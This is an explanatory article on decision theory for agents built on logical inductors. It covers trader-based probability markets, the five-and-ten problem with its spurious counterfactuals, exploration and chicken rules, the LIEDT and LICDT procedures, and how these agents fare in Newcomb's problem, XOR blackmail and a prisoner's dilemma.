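# How agents built on logical inductors decide in Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and related cases

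## Logical inductors and the decision problems set for them

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it runs. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit that works on the theory of artificial agents, published the idea in 2016. Others soon asked how an agent would behave if it acted on beliefs from such an algorithm. They were most interested in puzzles such as Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail, in which somebody predicts the agent, so the agent has to reason about its own reasoning. Most of this work appeared as technical posts on research forums between 2017 and 2021. Some posts contain full proofs, but much of the material consists of sketches and conjectures.

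### Why a program would be unsure of mathematics

If an agent is a computer program with access to its own source code, the sentence "this program outputs 'left' on this input" is a mathematical statement, like a claim about a distant digit of π. It is already true or false, and settling it takes only computation, with no observation of the outside world. But the agent can't settle it in advance by running itself, because a program that first had to simulate its own entire run would never finish. For much the same reason, it can't simulate in advance another program that contains it, such as a predictor that runs a copy of its code. So while it deliberates, the agent is uncertain about things that follow logically from information it already has.

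Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical truths. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this law to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, because anything implies a mathematical truth. A perfect Bayesian reasoner must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

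An agent that obeyed the laws of probability exactly would be certain what it was going to do before it had deliberated. It would also give probability zero to every action it was not going to take. It then could not calculate how well things would go if it took one of those actions instead, because a conditional probability divides by the probability of its condition. Pure logic does not help, because anything follows from a false supposition. The agent needs sensible probabilities to use while the proof or computation is still out of reach.

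### Prices, traders and the criterion

Logical induction is modeled on a prediction market. Each sentence has a share that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On each day $n$, the inductor sets a price between 0 and 1 for each share and will buy or sell at that price. The price of the share for a sentence $\phi$, written $\mathbb{P}_n(\phi)$, is the inductor's probability for $\phi$ on day $n$.

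A logical inductor receives true sentences from the *deductive process*, a growing list of sentences that a slow but reliable procedure has so far shown to be true. In the standard example, the list on day $n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most $n$ characters. Designers of agents also add observations to the list.

The *traders* are programs. Each day a trader receives all prices up to and including that day's, and returns orders to buy or sell. Its running time may grow at most polynomially in $n$, which is what "efficient" means throughout this theory. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, because each day's prices and orders depend on each other. A trader that could jump from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents might leave no price at which the market settles.

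Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the sentence appears on the deductive list, the list doesn't rule out that the trader is losing money. From then on, every purchase brings a sure profit of 50 cents. The trader *exploits* the market because its possible losses are limited while its possible gains are not. More exactly, a trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, taken over every day and every assignment of true and false consistent with the list on that day, is bounded below but not above.

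A trader can do this without ever buying a sentence that the list will confirm. Suppose "$\phi$ or $\psi$" is provable but neither $\phi$ nor $\psi$ is. A trader buys ten shares of $\phi$ at 20 cents each and ten of $\psi$ at 30 cents each. The bundle costs 5 dollars and is worth at least 10 dollars however things turn out, and the trader can repeat the purchase forever if the prices don't change.

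A market is a logical inductor, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficient trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable one exists for every deductive process, and the proof gives the algorithm. It lists all efficient traders, holds each to a budget, and combines them into one trader, giving exponentially smaller weights to those further down the list. On day $n$ it searches for prices at which this combined trader can gain no more than $2^{-n}$ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the trades vary continuously with prices. The daily gains add up to less than a dollar, so the combined trader does not exploit the market. If any single trader did, the combined one would too. The criterion does not fix the order in which the traders are listed, so there are many logical inductors, and they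 need not agree early on.

### What the prices get right

The argument for each property of these prices is that, if the prices lacked it, some efficient trader could exploit the lack to make unlimited money.

**Provable patterns.** A slow program may output 0, 1 or 2 on every input even though no general proof of this exists. For any particular input $n$, running the program proves the claim, but this may take an enormous time. The theorem still applies, because it requires only that the sentences be quick to write down, not quick to prove. The price of "the output on input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" on day $n$ therefore tends to 1, long before the deductive process reaches that case. Otherwise, a trader could profit endlessly by buying whenever the price dipped below, say, 95 cents and waiting for the proof before buying again. The inductor also learns that the three outputs exclude one another,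 so its prices for them eventually sum to about 1, even while the correct output remains uncertain. An agent's possible actions exclude one another in the same way.

Some digits of π lie so far out that no efficient method predicts them. A logical inductor's price for the claim that such a digit is a 7 settles near 10 cents and stays there until the digit is computed. The theorem behind this calibration covers sequences of sentences in which no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out a subsequence that is true more often than the rest.

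A more general result about calibration is that if the share of true sentences among those priced at around 80 cents tends to a limit, that limit is about 80 per cent. The limit need not exist. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence whose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and so on, with every sentence in a block true or false together according to one unpredictable digit. A price of 50 cents is right for each sentence, yet after a long block the share of true sentences so far is far from half. Prompt feedback rules this out. If the results of earlier cases are available before the inductor has to price the next one, no efficient method can find a lasting bias in its prices. An agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of problem, and sees how each round came out, is in roughly that position.

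A logical inductor's prices are the output of a program, so there are sentences about them, and the inductor prices those sentences too. If it prices a sentence at 80 cents on day $n$, it will also put a price near $1 on "the price of that sentence today is between 70 and 90 cents". The guarantee doesn't cover a thin margin at each end of the interval, where the inductor may be unsure whether its own price falls inside. This margin shrinks with time.

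**Sentences about their own price.** That margin lets the inductor avoid paradox. A sentence can be built to be true exactly when its own price on day $n$ is below 80 cents. If the price were clearly lower, say 70 cents, the sentence would be true, and traders would buy and push the price up. If it were clearly higher, the sentence would be false, and they would sell and push it down. By the theorem, the price of a sentence of the form "my price today is below $p$" tends to $p$. In this example, the price ends up so close to 80 cents that no trader can tell which side it is on, and by any efficient test it looks 80 per cent likely to be just below. An agent that tries to do the opposite of whatever it expects itself to do creates a problem of the same form for its inductor.

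A logical inductor's current price for a sentence is close to its current expectation of the sentence's price at a given later time, so it does not hold a sentence at 30 cents while expecting to move it to 60. By a related theorem, which Garrabrant and colleagues call self-trust, the inductor assigns a sentence a probability of roughly 95 per cent or more on the supposition that its later price will be above 95 cents, even if it now considers the sentence unlikely. The theorem blurs the threshold slightly to allow for paradoxical sentences, such as one that is true exactly when its own later price is below 50 cents. On the strict supposition that the later price will be 50 cents or more, that sentence is false, and the inductor learns to treat it as false under that supposition.

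### Uncertain quantities and conditional expectations

An agent wants to know how much utility an action will bring, which is a number rather than a yes-or-no answer. A *logically uncertain variable* is a formula that provably picks out exactly one number, even if nobody has worked out which. "1 if there are infinitely many twin primes, 0 otherwise" is an example if the axioms settle the question. Other examples are the output of a long computation and the utility $U$ that an agent's environment, written as a program, will return.

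For a quantity $X$ between 0 and 1 the inductor's expectation on day $n$ averages its prices for "$X$ is greater than $i/n$":

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{P}_n(X > i/n)$$

On day 4, for instance, there are four thresholds: 0, ¼, ½ and ¾. If the prices for exceeding them are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the expectation is their sum, 2.4, divided by 4, or 0.6. The number of thresholds grows by one each day, which makes the approximation finer.

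The conditional probability of $\phi$ given $\psi$ is the price of "$\phi$ and $\psi$" divided by the price of $\psi$, capped at 1. The cap is needed because an inductor that has not yet learned how "and" works might price the conjunction at 12 cents and $\psi$ at 1 cent, which would give a probability of 1,200 per cent. Putting conditional prices into the sum above gives the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}_n(U \mid A = a)$, the inductor's estimate of the agent's utility supposing that the agent takes action $a$. Nearly every agent design in this literature uses this estimate.

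The theorems about logical inductors give no guarantees about conditioning on actions that a deterministic agent does not take. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor conditioned on a sentence is again a logical inductor, for the original axioms with that sentence added, but their guarantees assume consistent axioms. If the agent does not take action $a$, then adding "the agent takes action $a$" to a theory that can compute the agent's output produces a contradiction. When a condition has a price of exactly zero, they set every conditional probability to 1, so an action that the inductor had ruled out completely would get the highest possible expected utility. They adopt this convention to keep the theorems tidy and invite readers to ignore it. The usual remedy for the missing guarantees is exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each action at times its inductor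 cannot predict.

Two more limitations apply to everything built on these results. The first is that the guarantees hold only in the limit. One could replace every price on day 23 with zero and the market would still be a logical inductor, because no finite stretch of bad behaviour violates the criterion. There is also no computable bound on how long one must wait for good behaviour. If a general formula gave the day by which the price of a provable sentence would be close to 1 and stay there, one could use it to decide which sentences are provable, and no algorithm can do that. The second limitation is that the algorithm is extremely slow. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is not for practical use and compare it to Solomonoff induction, an uncomputable ideal of prediction from data whose value is theoretical. They add that it is not a decision-making algorithm. It supplies beliefs, so an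 agent built on it needs a separate rule for turning those beliefs into a choice.

### Four ideas about rational choice

*Evidential decision theory* recommends the action that the agent would be happiest to learn it had taken. For each action $a$, the agent conditions its beliefs on taking $a$ and calculates the expected utility $\sum_o P(o \mid a)\,u(o)$, where $o$ ranges over the possible outcomes. The calculation is the same whether the action causes the outcome or is merely evidence of it. A logical inductor fits this theory easily because it provides conditional expectations.

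*Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by what it causes, not by what it is evidence for. The agent holds fixed its probabilities for everything the action does not influence, including the past, and calculates the action's expected utility as $\sum_k P(k)\,u(a,k)$, where $k$ ranges over the possible states of those fixed matters. The two theories usually agree, because most of the good outcomes that an action is evidence for are its own effects. When they disagree, a causal agent needs an account of what its action influences, which a logical inductor does not provide.

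A choice may also have to be *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best once the agent knows its own probabilities of choosing each action. In a standard example, a man learns that Death will come for him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that Death has already picked the city by predicting, with excellent accuracy, where the man will be. If the man becomes sure that he is going to one city, the other looks safer, so neither choice is ratifiable. The two cities look equally good only when he is equally likely to go to each, and knowing those odds gives him no reason to change them. The self-referential sentence with its price stuck at 80 cents has much the same structure.

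An ordinary agent observes something, updates its beliefs and then picks the best action. An *updateless* agent compares whole policies ("if this happens, do that; otherwise do the other") using the beliefs it had before the observation. It then takes the action that the best policy prescribes, even if that action looks like a mistake given what it has since learned. For an agent that learns only by observing, those earlier beliefs are its prior. For an agent that also learns mathematics by thinking for longer, it is less clear which earlier beliefs to use. The further back it goes, the less it has committed itself by what it has worked out, but the worse its beliefs are about everything, including the consequences of the policies it has to compare.

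### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque one. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A highly reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put a million dollars in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the agent to take both.

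Evidential decision theory takes one box. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of 990,000 dollars and two-boxing has 11,000. With these payoffs, any accuracy above 50.05 per cent favours one-boxing. Causal decision theory takes both boxes. Their contents are already fixed, and whatever probability the agent gives to a full box, taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more. One-boxing is also not ratifiable under causal decision theory, since an agent that is sure it will take one box, and so expects the million to be there, still does better by taking both. An updateless agent evaluates policies from before the prediction, expects one-boxers to find the box full, and takes one box.

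Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers end up rich. Two-boxers usually reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and that a two-boxer makes the best of the poorer situation it was always going to face. The dispute is more complicated when the agent is a program, because the predictor may compute its prediction from the agent's source code. The verbal statement of the problem does not specify how powerful this computation is compared with the agent's own reasoning about what it will do.

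### XOR blackmail

In the second problem, XOR blackmail, the agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would mean a million dollars of damage. A predictor known for its honesty and accuracy has found out whether the rumour is true and has forecast what the agent would do on receiving a letter that asks for 1,000 dollars. It sends the letter if either the house has termites or the agent will pay, but not both (the "exclusive or", or XOR, of the name). With a perfect predictor there are four cases, depending on whether the house has termites and whether the agent would pay on receiving the letter.

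| | No termites | Termites |
|---|---|---|
| Agent who would pay | Letter arrives; loses 1,000 | No letter; loses 1,000,000 |
| Agent who would refuse | No letter; loses nothing | Letter arrives; loses 1,000,000 |

On the usual account, an agent that follows evidential decision theory pays the 1,000 dollars when it receives the letter. Given the letter, paying means that the house is sound and refusing means that it has termites, so the agent expects a much better outcome if it pays. An agent that follows causal decision theory refuses, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites.

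The updateless agent also refuses, because paying does not make termites any less likely. As the table shows, paying only determines whether the letter arrives when there are termites or when there are none. If the prior chance of termites is 1 per cent, an agent that refuses has an expected loss of 10,000 dollars. An agent that pays has an expected loss of 10,990 dollars, because it also hands over 1,000 dollars in the 99 per cent of cases where the house has no termites. Evidential decision theory, which pays, therefore loses more here than causal decision theory, but it does better in Newcomb's problem, where it collects the million.

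## Learning the value of actions not taken

The *five-and-ten problem* is the simplest problem that an agent built on a logical inductor can get wrong. The agent chooses between 5 dollars and 10 dollars, more money is better, and there is no predictor. The problem is hard only for agents that reason about their own source code.

The difficulty first appeared in agents that choose by searching for proofs. Let $A$ be the agent's action and $U$ the amount it receives. Suppose the agent searches for a proof of the sentence "if $A = 5$ then $U = 5$, and if $A = 10$ then $U = 0$". It takes 5 if it finds one and 10 otherwise. If the agent found a proof, it would take 5, so the condition "$A = 10$" would be false. An "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the whole sentence would be true. This reasoning can be formalized in the proof system, so the system can prove that if the sentence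 is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, a result about formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the system can then prove the sentence itself. A long enough search finds the proof, and the agent takes 5. The false-looking claim about taking 10 is called a *spurious counterfactual*.

An agent that uses probabilities in place of proofs can still have this problem. It can learn from experience that 10 is more than 5, but it only gets experience of the actions it takes.

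### How a rich trader keeps the agent on 5

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, sets the problem for a sequence of agents $A_1, A_2, \ldots$, where $A_n$ uses an inductor that has run for $n$ days. The utility is $U_n = A_n/10$, so taking 5 brings ½ and taking 10 brings 1. The agent compares two conditional expectations:

$$A_n = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 5) > \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 10) \\ 10 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

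The agent's program runs the inductor. The inductor sets prices for sentences about what the agent does without running the agent, so there is no infinite loop.

Ideally $A_n$ would tend to 10, but Garrabrant sketches a logical inductor for which it tends to 5. The inductor resembles the standard construction, except that one trader starts with most of the money and spends it on *conditional contracts*, which are bets that lapse if their condition turns out false.

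A trader can assemble such a contract from ordinary shares. Suppose "$A_n = 10$" costs 2 cents and "$A_n = 10$ and $U_n > ½$" costs 1 cent. The conditional probability that the utility exceeds ½, given that the agent takes 10, is then one half. To bet against the utility exceeding ½, the trader sells one share of the longer sentence for 1 cent and spends that cent on half a share of "$A_n = 10$". If the agent takes 5, both sentences are false and the trader breaks even. If the agent takes 10, the utility is 1, so the trader owes a dollar on the share it sold, collects 50 cents on the half share, and loses 50 cents overall.

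These trades push the price of the longer sentence down and the price of "$A_n = 10$" up, so the conditional probability falls. A trader with enough money can do this at every threshold in the sum that defines the expectation, until $\mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 10)$ is close to 0. The trader bets accurately on what happens if the agent takes 5, which keeps that expectation near ½. The agent compares ½ with 0 and takes 5. Because the agent did not take 10, the false bets about taking 10 lapse. The bets about taking 5 were fair, so the trader still has all its money for the next round.

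A trader with better information can't correct the price. If it bets that taking 10 would bring a utility of 1, its contracts also lapse, so it never earns enough to move the price. Since no trader makes unlimited profits from contracts that always lapse, the market still satisfies the logical induction criterion.

This is consistent with the theorem about provable patterns, even though "if $A_n = 10$ then $U_n = 1$" has a short proof for every $n$. The theorem forces the price of "$A_n = 10$ and $U_n \le ½$" towards zero, but the price of "$A_n = 10$" also goes to zero because the agent keeps taking 5. The conditional probability is therefore a ratio of two prices that both approach zero. Suppose "$A_n = 10$" costs a tenth of a cent and "$A_n = 10$ and $U_n > ½$" costs a thousandth of a cent. Both sentences are false, so both prices are within a tenth of a cent of their correct value, zero.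 Yet the conditional probability that taking 10 brings more than ½ is 1 per cent, when it should be 100 per cent.

The construction assumes that the results of round $n$ appear on the deductive list by day $n+1$. Until they do, the list leaves open the possibility that the agent took 10 and the trader lost, so the trader's money is tied up. If the results come later, the same construction works on a subsequence of rounds spaced far enough apart for each result to arrive before the next round.

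### Replies to the example

In a comment on Garrabrant's post, the forum user cousin_it pointed out that agents with a halting oracle (a device that answers questions no program can answer) solve five-and-ten without a special safeguard. That suggested to him that the problem came from the approximation rather than the ideal it approximates.

Sam Eisenstat replied that ideas about provability do handle this particular example and fit naturally with logical induction. One would build the inductor so that its prices obey propositional logic on every day, not only in the limit, and so that it gives probability 1 to every sentence already proved. He gave no proof, but the argument is short. "If $A_n = 10$ then $U_n = 1$" follows immediately from the definition of $U_n$, so it would have probability 1. The price of "$A_n = 10$ and $U_n \le ½$" would then be exactly zero, where before it was only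 small. As long as "$A_n = 10$" had a positive price, however small, all of that price would go to cases in which the utility is 1. The expected utility conditional on taking 10 would therefore be 1, and the rich trader could not change that.

Eisenstat did not think that this removed the difficulty. The agents of interest face problems in which they lack the computing power to prove what each action would bring, so they must generalise from past cases. If the second option paid out the result of a computation far too long to run, the inductor would have no proved implication to respect, and the problem with the rich trader would return. He described five-and-ten as an illustration of that wider problem, which he expected would need new ideas.

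Another commenter, William_S, asked whether a single trader with most of the wealth is representative of how such agents fail. Eisenstat answered that nobody can analyse the dynamics of a logical inductor very precisely, so researchers often resort to something like worst-case analysis. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, though he called that a difficult question. The construction shows that the logical induction criterion alone does not rule out this behaviour, but not that a typical inductor behaves this way.

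On one interpretation from 2026, the agent has not failed. The algorithm lists its traders in an arbitrary order, and traders near the top influence early prices far more than those further down. On this view, the order is a built-in bias, and an agent's preferences are whatever best predicts its actions. An agent that takes 5 for ever would then strongly prefer 5, and the function $A_n/10$ would be the wrong description of its preferences. Anyone who wants it to take 10 can reorder the traders.

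That may be a reasonable way to describe an agent from outside, but it is less useful to a designer who wrote $A_n/10$ into the program because that was the goal. To fix the agent by reordering, the designer would have to know which early traders hold such bets. When the value of each action is unknown, the designer can't identify those traders without already knowing the answer to the problem.

William_S also proposed a fix in which the inductor brings in wealthy traders to bet on every action when the agent faces a decision. Each action would then always have a probability of at least some small $\varepsilon$, and the troublesome trader would lose its money. Eisenstat replied that a higher probability would not make that trader lose money, because its contracts lapse whenever the agent takes 5, regardless of the probability assigned beforehand. The trader can lose money only if the agent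 sometimes takes 10.

### Making every action happen sometimes

That is the purpose of exploration. Garrabrant's second agent adds two lines at the top of the first one, and the first line that applies decides the action:

$$A_n = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } \mathbb{P}_n(A_n = 5) < \varepsilon \\ 10 & \text{if } \mathbb{P}_n(A_n = 10) < \varepsilon \\ 5 & \text{if } \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 5) > \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 10) \\ 10 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

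The agent takes any action to which its inductor assigns probability less than $\varepsilon$. This rule, called *p-chicken*, makes the agent do something else whenever it is too sure what it will do.

Suppose the rich trader is still in control and the agent still favors 5. "The agent takes 10" is then true exactly when its own price is below $\varepsilon$. Its price tends to $\varepsilon$, just as the price of the self-referential sentence settled at 80 cents, so the agent ends up taking 10 at a rate of roughly $\varepsilon$.

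Now the false contracts are sometimes settled. A trader that has pushed the conditional probability of a high utility down to almost nothing loses nearly a dollar per contract each time the agent takes 10, and gains nothing in between. It runs out of money, and the traders that bet correctly then set the prices.

The ratio of prices leads to the same conclusion. The price of "$A_n = 10$ and $U_n \le ½$" still tends to zero, but the price of "$A_n = 10$", which divides it, no longer does, because it can't stay below $\varepsilon$. Division therefore multiplies an error in the first price by at most about $1/\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 per cent, an error of a hundredth of a cent in that price becomes an error of at most one percentage point in the conditional probability. As the price error vanishes, so does the error in the conditional probability. The conditional expectation of taking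 10 then goes to 1, and the agent switches to taking 10.

Garrabrant states that the agent converges to taking 10 on all but a proportion $\varepsilon$ of rounds. More exactly, the *lower density* of taking 5 is at most $\varepsilon$, meaning the running share of rounds on which the agent takes 5 keeps returning to $\varepsilon$ or below. A bound on only the lower density fits the weaker guarantees that a logical inductor has without prompt feedback.

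$A_n$ gets its evidence from the exploratory steps of $A_1, A_2, \ldots, A_{n-1}$, which are simpler agents with less developed inductors. It relies on the value an action had for these predecessors as a guide to the action's value now.

### A sentence that marks the exploratory steps

A second way to explore uses a separate sentence $S_n$, constructed to be true exactly when its own price is below $\varepsilon$:

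$$S_n \leftrightarrow \mathbb{P}_n(S_n) < \varepsilon$$

The agent reads the price of $S_n$ from its inductor. If the price is below $\varepsilon$, $S_n$ is true and the agent explores. Otherwise, it chooses as usual. Under p-chicken the agent explores only when it is nearly certain of its action, but the rate at which $S_n$ is true does not depend on what the agent is inclined to do.

The price of $S_n$ tends to $\varepsilon$, and no efficient predictor can foresee the exploratory steps, because a trader could exploit any quick rule that predicted them better than the price did. Suppose such a rule picked out infinitely many days on which $S_n$ was true 5 per cent of the time, while the price of $S_n$ stayed near 1 per cent. A trader could buy a share on each of those days for about a cent and collect 5 cents on average. Its profits would grow without limit, which the logical induction criterion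 rules out. If a rule picked out days on which $S_n$ was true less often than its price implied, a trader could profit in the same way by selling. So in the long run no efficient method does better than giving each exploratory step a probability of about $\varepsilon$. Flipping a biased coin would have the same effect, but this agent is a deterministic program.

The protection works only against efficient methods that respond continuously to prices. Anyone who knows the exact price of $S_n$ can tell whether the agent will explore by checking whether the price is below $\varepsilon$. Traders cannot use this check because their orders must vary continuously with the price, which is almost exactly $\varepsilon$. Garrabrant and colleagues note that anyone with enough computing power to calculate the price to the necessary precision can determine whether such a sentence is true. A predictor that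 can run the agent's inductor can therefore predict when the agent will explore.

When $S_n$ is true, the agent takes the action $a$ with the lowest $\mathbb{P}_n(A_n = a \mid S_n)$, which is the action it least expects to take given that it is exploring. This spreads the exploratory steps evenly across the actions. If the agent had been neglecting one action on these steps, the inductor would come to give that action the lowest conditional probability, and the agent would take it next. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, the agent takes each one at a rate of at least $\varepsilon/|\mathcal{A}|$ in the limit. If $\varepsilon$ is 2 per cent and there are four actions, this minimum rate is one decision in 200.

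### Threats that a proof-based agent never carries out

The *chicken rule* is similar to exploration, but it is used by agents that search for proofs. The agent first checks whether it can prove that it will not take some action, and if it finds a proof, it takes that action immediately. For five-and-ten, a commenter in the forum discussion *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* gives the rule as "do 10 upon proving A = 5" and warns against confusing a proof that the agent takes 5 with the agent actually taking 5. An agent that follows the rule would take 10 after finding such a proof.

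The chicken rule blocks the spurious proof. Suppose the agent's proof system could prove that taking 10 brings 0. It can also prove, from the set-up of the problem, that taking 10 brings 10, so it could prove that the agent does not take 10. With a long enough search the agent would find this proof, the rule would make it take 10, and the system would have proved something false about a computation it can check. A consistent system can't do that, so the spurious proof does not exist.

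The agent has to act on its threat only if the proof system is inconsistent. Otherwise, the rule just prevents the agent from finding proofs about its own action, which gives it the benefit of an experiment without having to perform one.

An agent with a logical inductor has to carry out the chicken rule's threat, which is to take an action it expects not to take, at a rate of about $\varepsilon$. A proof-based agent never has to, because a proof of "I will not take 10" would lead to a contradiction, so the rule excludes the proof. But an inductor's beliefs come from traders winning and losing money, and a contract on an action that never happens doesn't change any trader's wealth. By sometimes taking such actions, the agent can learn their value even when it can't prove their consequences.

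### The two decision procedures

When the agent explores, every conditional expectation it needs is conditioned on an event whose probability stays above zero. Soon after developing the logical inductor, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were discussing two decision procedures of this kind, logical-inductor evidential decision theory (LIEDT) and logical-inductor causal decision theory (LICDT), mainly as baselines for better designs to improve on.

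Both procedures start from a finite set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, an exploration rate $\varepsilon$, a utility $U_n$ written as a logically uncertain variable, and a deductive process that includes whatever the agent has observed. LIEDT then works as follows:

1. Run the inductor for $n$ days to obtain the prices $\mathbb{P}_n$.
2. If $\mathbb{P}_n(S_n) < \varepsilon$, take the action $a$ with the lowest $\mathbb{P}_n(A_n = a \mid S_n)$ and stop.
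3. Otherwise, take the action $a$ with the highest $\mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = a)$.

LICDT is the same except in the last step, where it takes the action with the highest

$$\mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = a \text{ and } S_n).$$

LIEDT estimates how well things go when the agent takes $a$ for any reason, while LICDT estimates how well they go when the agent takes $a$ as an exploratory step. The extra condition is meant to work like random assignment in a medical trial. Patients who choose to take a medicine may differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups can mislead, and researchers assign the medicine at random instead. Exploration is similarly meant to separate the action from the agent's reasons for choosing it, so that whatever still follows the action should be caused by it. LICDT uses exploration to try to get a causal estimate from an inductor that has no notion of cause.

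The extra condition also leaves LICDT with less evidence. For each action, even the one it takes nearly all the time, it uses only a fraction $\varepsilon/|\mathcal{A}|$ of the rounds. With four actions and an $\varepsilon$ of 2 per cent, the price of the condition "$A_n = a$ and $S_n$" is about half a cent, so the estimate magnifies an error in the price of an outcome roughly 200-fold. LIEDT has this problem only with actions it rarely chooses.

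Because observations enter the deductive process before the agent chooses, both procedures update on everything they have seen. Neither is updateless.

### What exploration costs

An agent that explores will sometimes take actions it has every reason to believe are terrible. Garrabrant calls this the obvious problem, since an agent that makes many decisions will face a disastrous option sooner or later. With two actions and an $\varepsilon$ of 2 per cent, an agent that makes a thousand decisions takes the worse action about ten times. The agent can't start over after a mistake, and some actions, such as shutting itself off, can't be undone. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes disasters rarer but leaves less evidence about the neglected actions, and no rate above zero removes the risk. Asymptotic decision theory, a later design, tries to do without exploration altogether.

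Garrabrant is more concerned that exploration gives the agent two ways of coming to take the same action. The agent may take it because that action has the highest expected utility or because the exploration rule forces it to, and the consequences can differ between the two. They may take different amounts of time to compute, and an environment can punish exploration itself, as in the Troll Bridge problem. Exploratory actions are also unpredictable by design, whereas deliberate ones are usually easy to predict.

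In Garrabrant's example, LIEDT plays a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Its opponent tries to copy LIEDT's move by predicting it, using about as much computing power as LIEDT has. Suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0.

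Suppose the agent starts out cooperating. The opponent predicts this and cooperates too, so each gets 0.6. Occasionally the agent explores by defecting. The opponent can't predict this, so it still cooperates, and the agent gets 1 instead of 0.6. The inductor learns from these rounds that defection pays better, and the agent begins to defect on purpose. The opponent learns to expect this and defects as well, which leaves both players with 0.2. Exploration doesn't lead the agent back to cooperation, because when it cooperates unexpectedly, the opponent still defects and the agent gets 0. At every stage, the agent's estimates are accurate for the rounds in which it tried the other action. But the opponent couldn't match its move in those rounds, so the agent never learns from them what it would get by cooperating predictably.

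## Newcomb's problem against weaker, equal and stronger predictors

LIEDT ends up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma because its opponent can predict its deliberate moves but not its exploratory ones. For the same reason, it takes both boxes in some versions of Newcomb's problem, although evidential decision theory is supposed to recommend taking only one. Its choice depends on whether the predictor knows more about the agent's action than the agent does.

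### A predictor that shares the agent's forecast

In the simplest model, the predictor consults the agent's own inductor. Let $A_n = 1$ mean that the agent takes only the opaque box and $A_n = 2$ that it takes both. The predictor puts a prize of 10 in the opaque box with probability $\mathbb{P}_n(A_n = 1)$, which is the inductor's price for one-boxing on day $n$. The transparent box is worth 1. Averaging over the predictor's randomness, the agent's utility is

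$$U_n = 10\,\mathbb{P}_n(A_n = 1) - \mathbb{I}(A_n = 1)$$

where $\mathbb{I}(A_n = 1)$ is 1 if the agent one-boxes and 0 otherwise. The formula charges a one-boxer 1 for leaving the transparent box behind, where the usual story pays a two-boxer 1 for taking it. This shifts every payoff by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice.

Against this predictor, LIEDT converges to two-boxing on all the rounds when it isn't exploring. To prove this, write $p_n$ for $\mathbb{P}_n(A_n = 1)$. The inductor becomes nearly certain of its own price $p_n$. It stays nearly certain when it conditions on either action, because exploration keeps the price of each action away from zero. The two conditional expectations therefore approach

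$$\mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 1) \approx 10p_n - 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 2) \approx 10p_n.$$

Two-boxing looks better by 1 whatever $p_n$ is. Once the error in each estimate is below ½, LIEDT takes both boxes every time it deliberates. The argument also works for LICDT, because adding "the agent is exploring" to the condition does not change $p_n$.

The usual evidential argument for one-boxing is that choosing one box is evidence of a favorable prediction. Here the prediction is a number the agent has already computed, so its choice can't give it new evidence about the prediction. If $p_n$ is 0.7, the agent expects 6 from one-boxing and 7 from two-boxing.

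But $p_n$ also depends on what the agent usually does. If an agent one-boxes with probability $p$ and its inductor has learned this, it earns $10p - p = 9p$ on average. With an $\varepsilon$ of 2 per cent, LIEDT ends up one-boxing on 1 per cent of rounds, all of them exploratory, and averages 0.09. An agent that one-boxed on 99 per cent of rounds would average 8.91. The most an agent can earn on a single round is 10, by taking both boxes when the predictor is sure it will one-box. No agent can do this regularly, because its inductor would learn the pattern.

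Garrabrant's version of the problem reuses the agent from five-and-ten, with its exploration rule. The utility is now

$$U_n = \frac{A_n + 100\,\mathbb{P}_n(A_n = 5)}{1000}$$

and taking 5 corresponds to one-boxing. An agent that always took 5, and whose inductor expected this, would get 105/1000, or 0.105. One that always took 10 would get 0.010. Yet for any given forecast, taking 10 brings 0.005 more than taking 5, and exploration shows the agent exactly this difference. Garrabrant concludes that it converges to taking 10 almost always, which earns it less than a tenth of what it could have had.

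The result is not specific to logical inductors. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies ordinary learning programs that keep a running estimate of the reward from each action and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. In its model, the opaque box contains 10 with a probability equal to the agent's own probability of one-boxing, and the transparent box contains 5. Always one-boxing earns 10, and always two-boxing earns 5. The paper proves that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, then the policy must be ratifiable. The only ratifiable policy in this model is to two-box every time.

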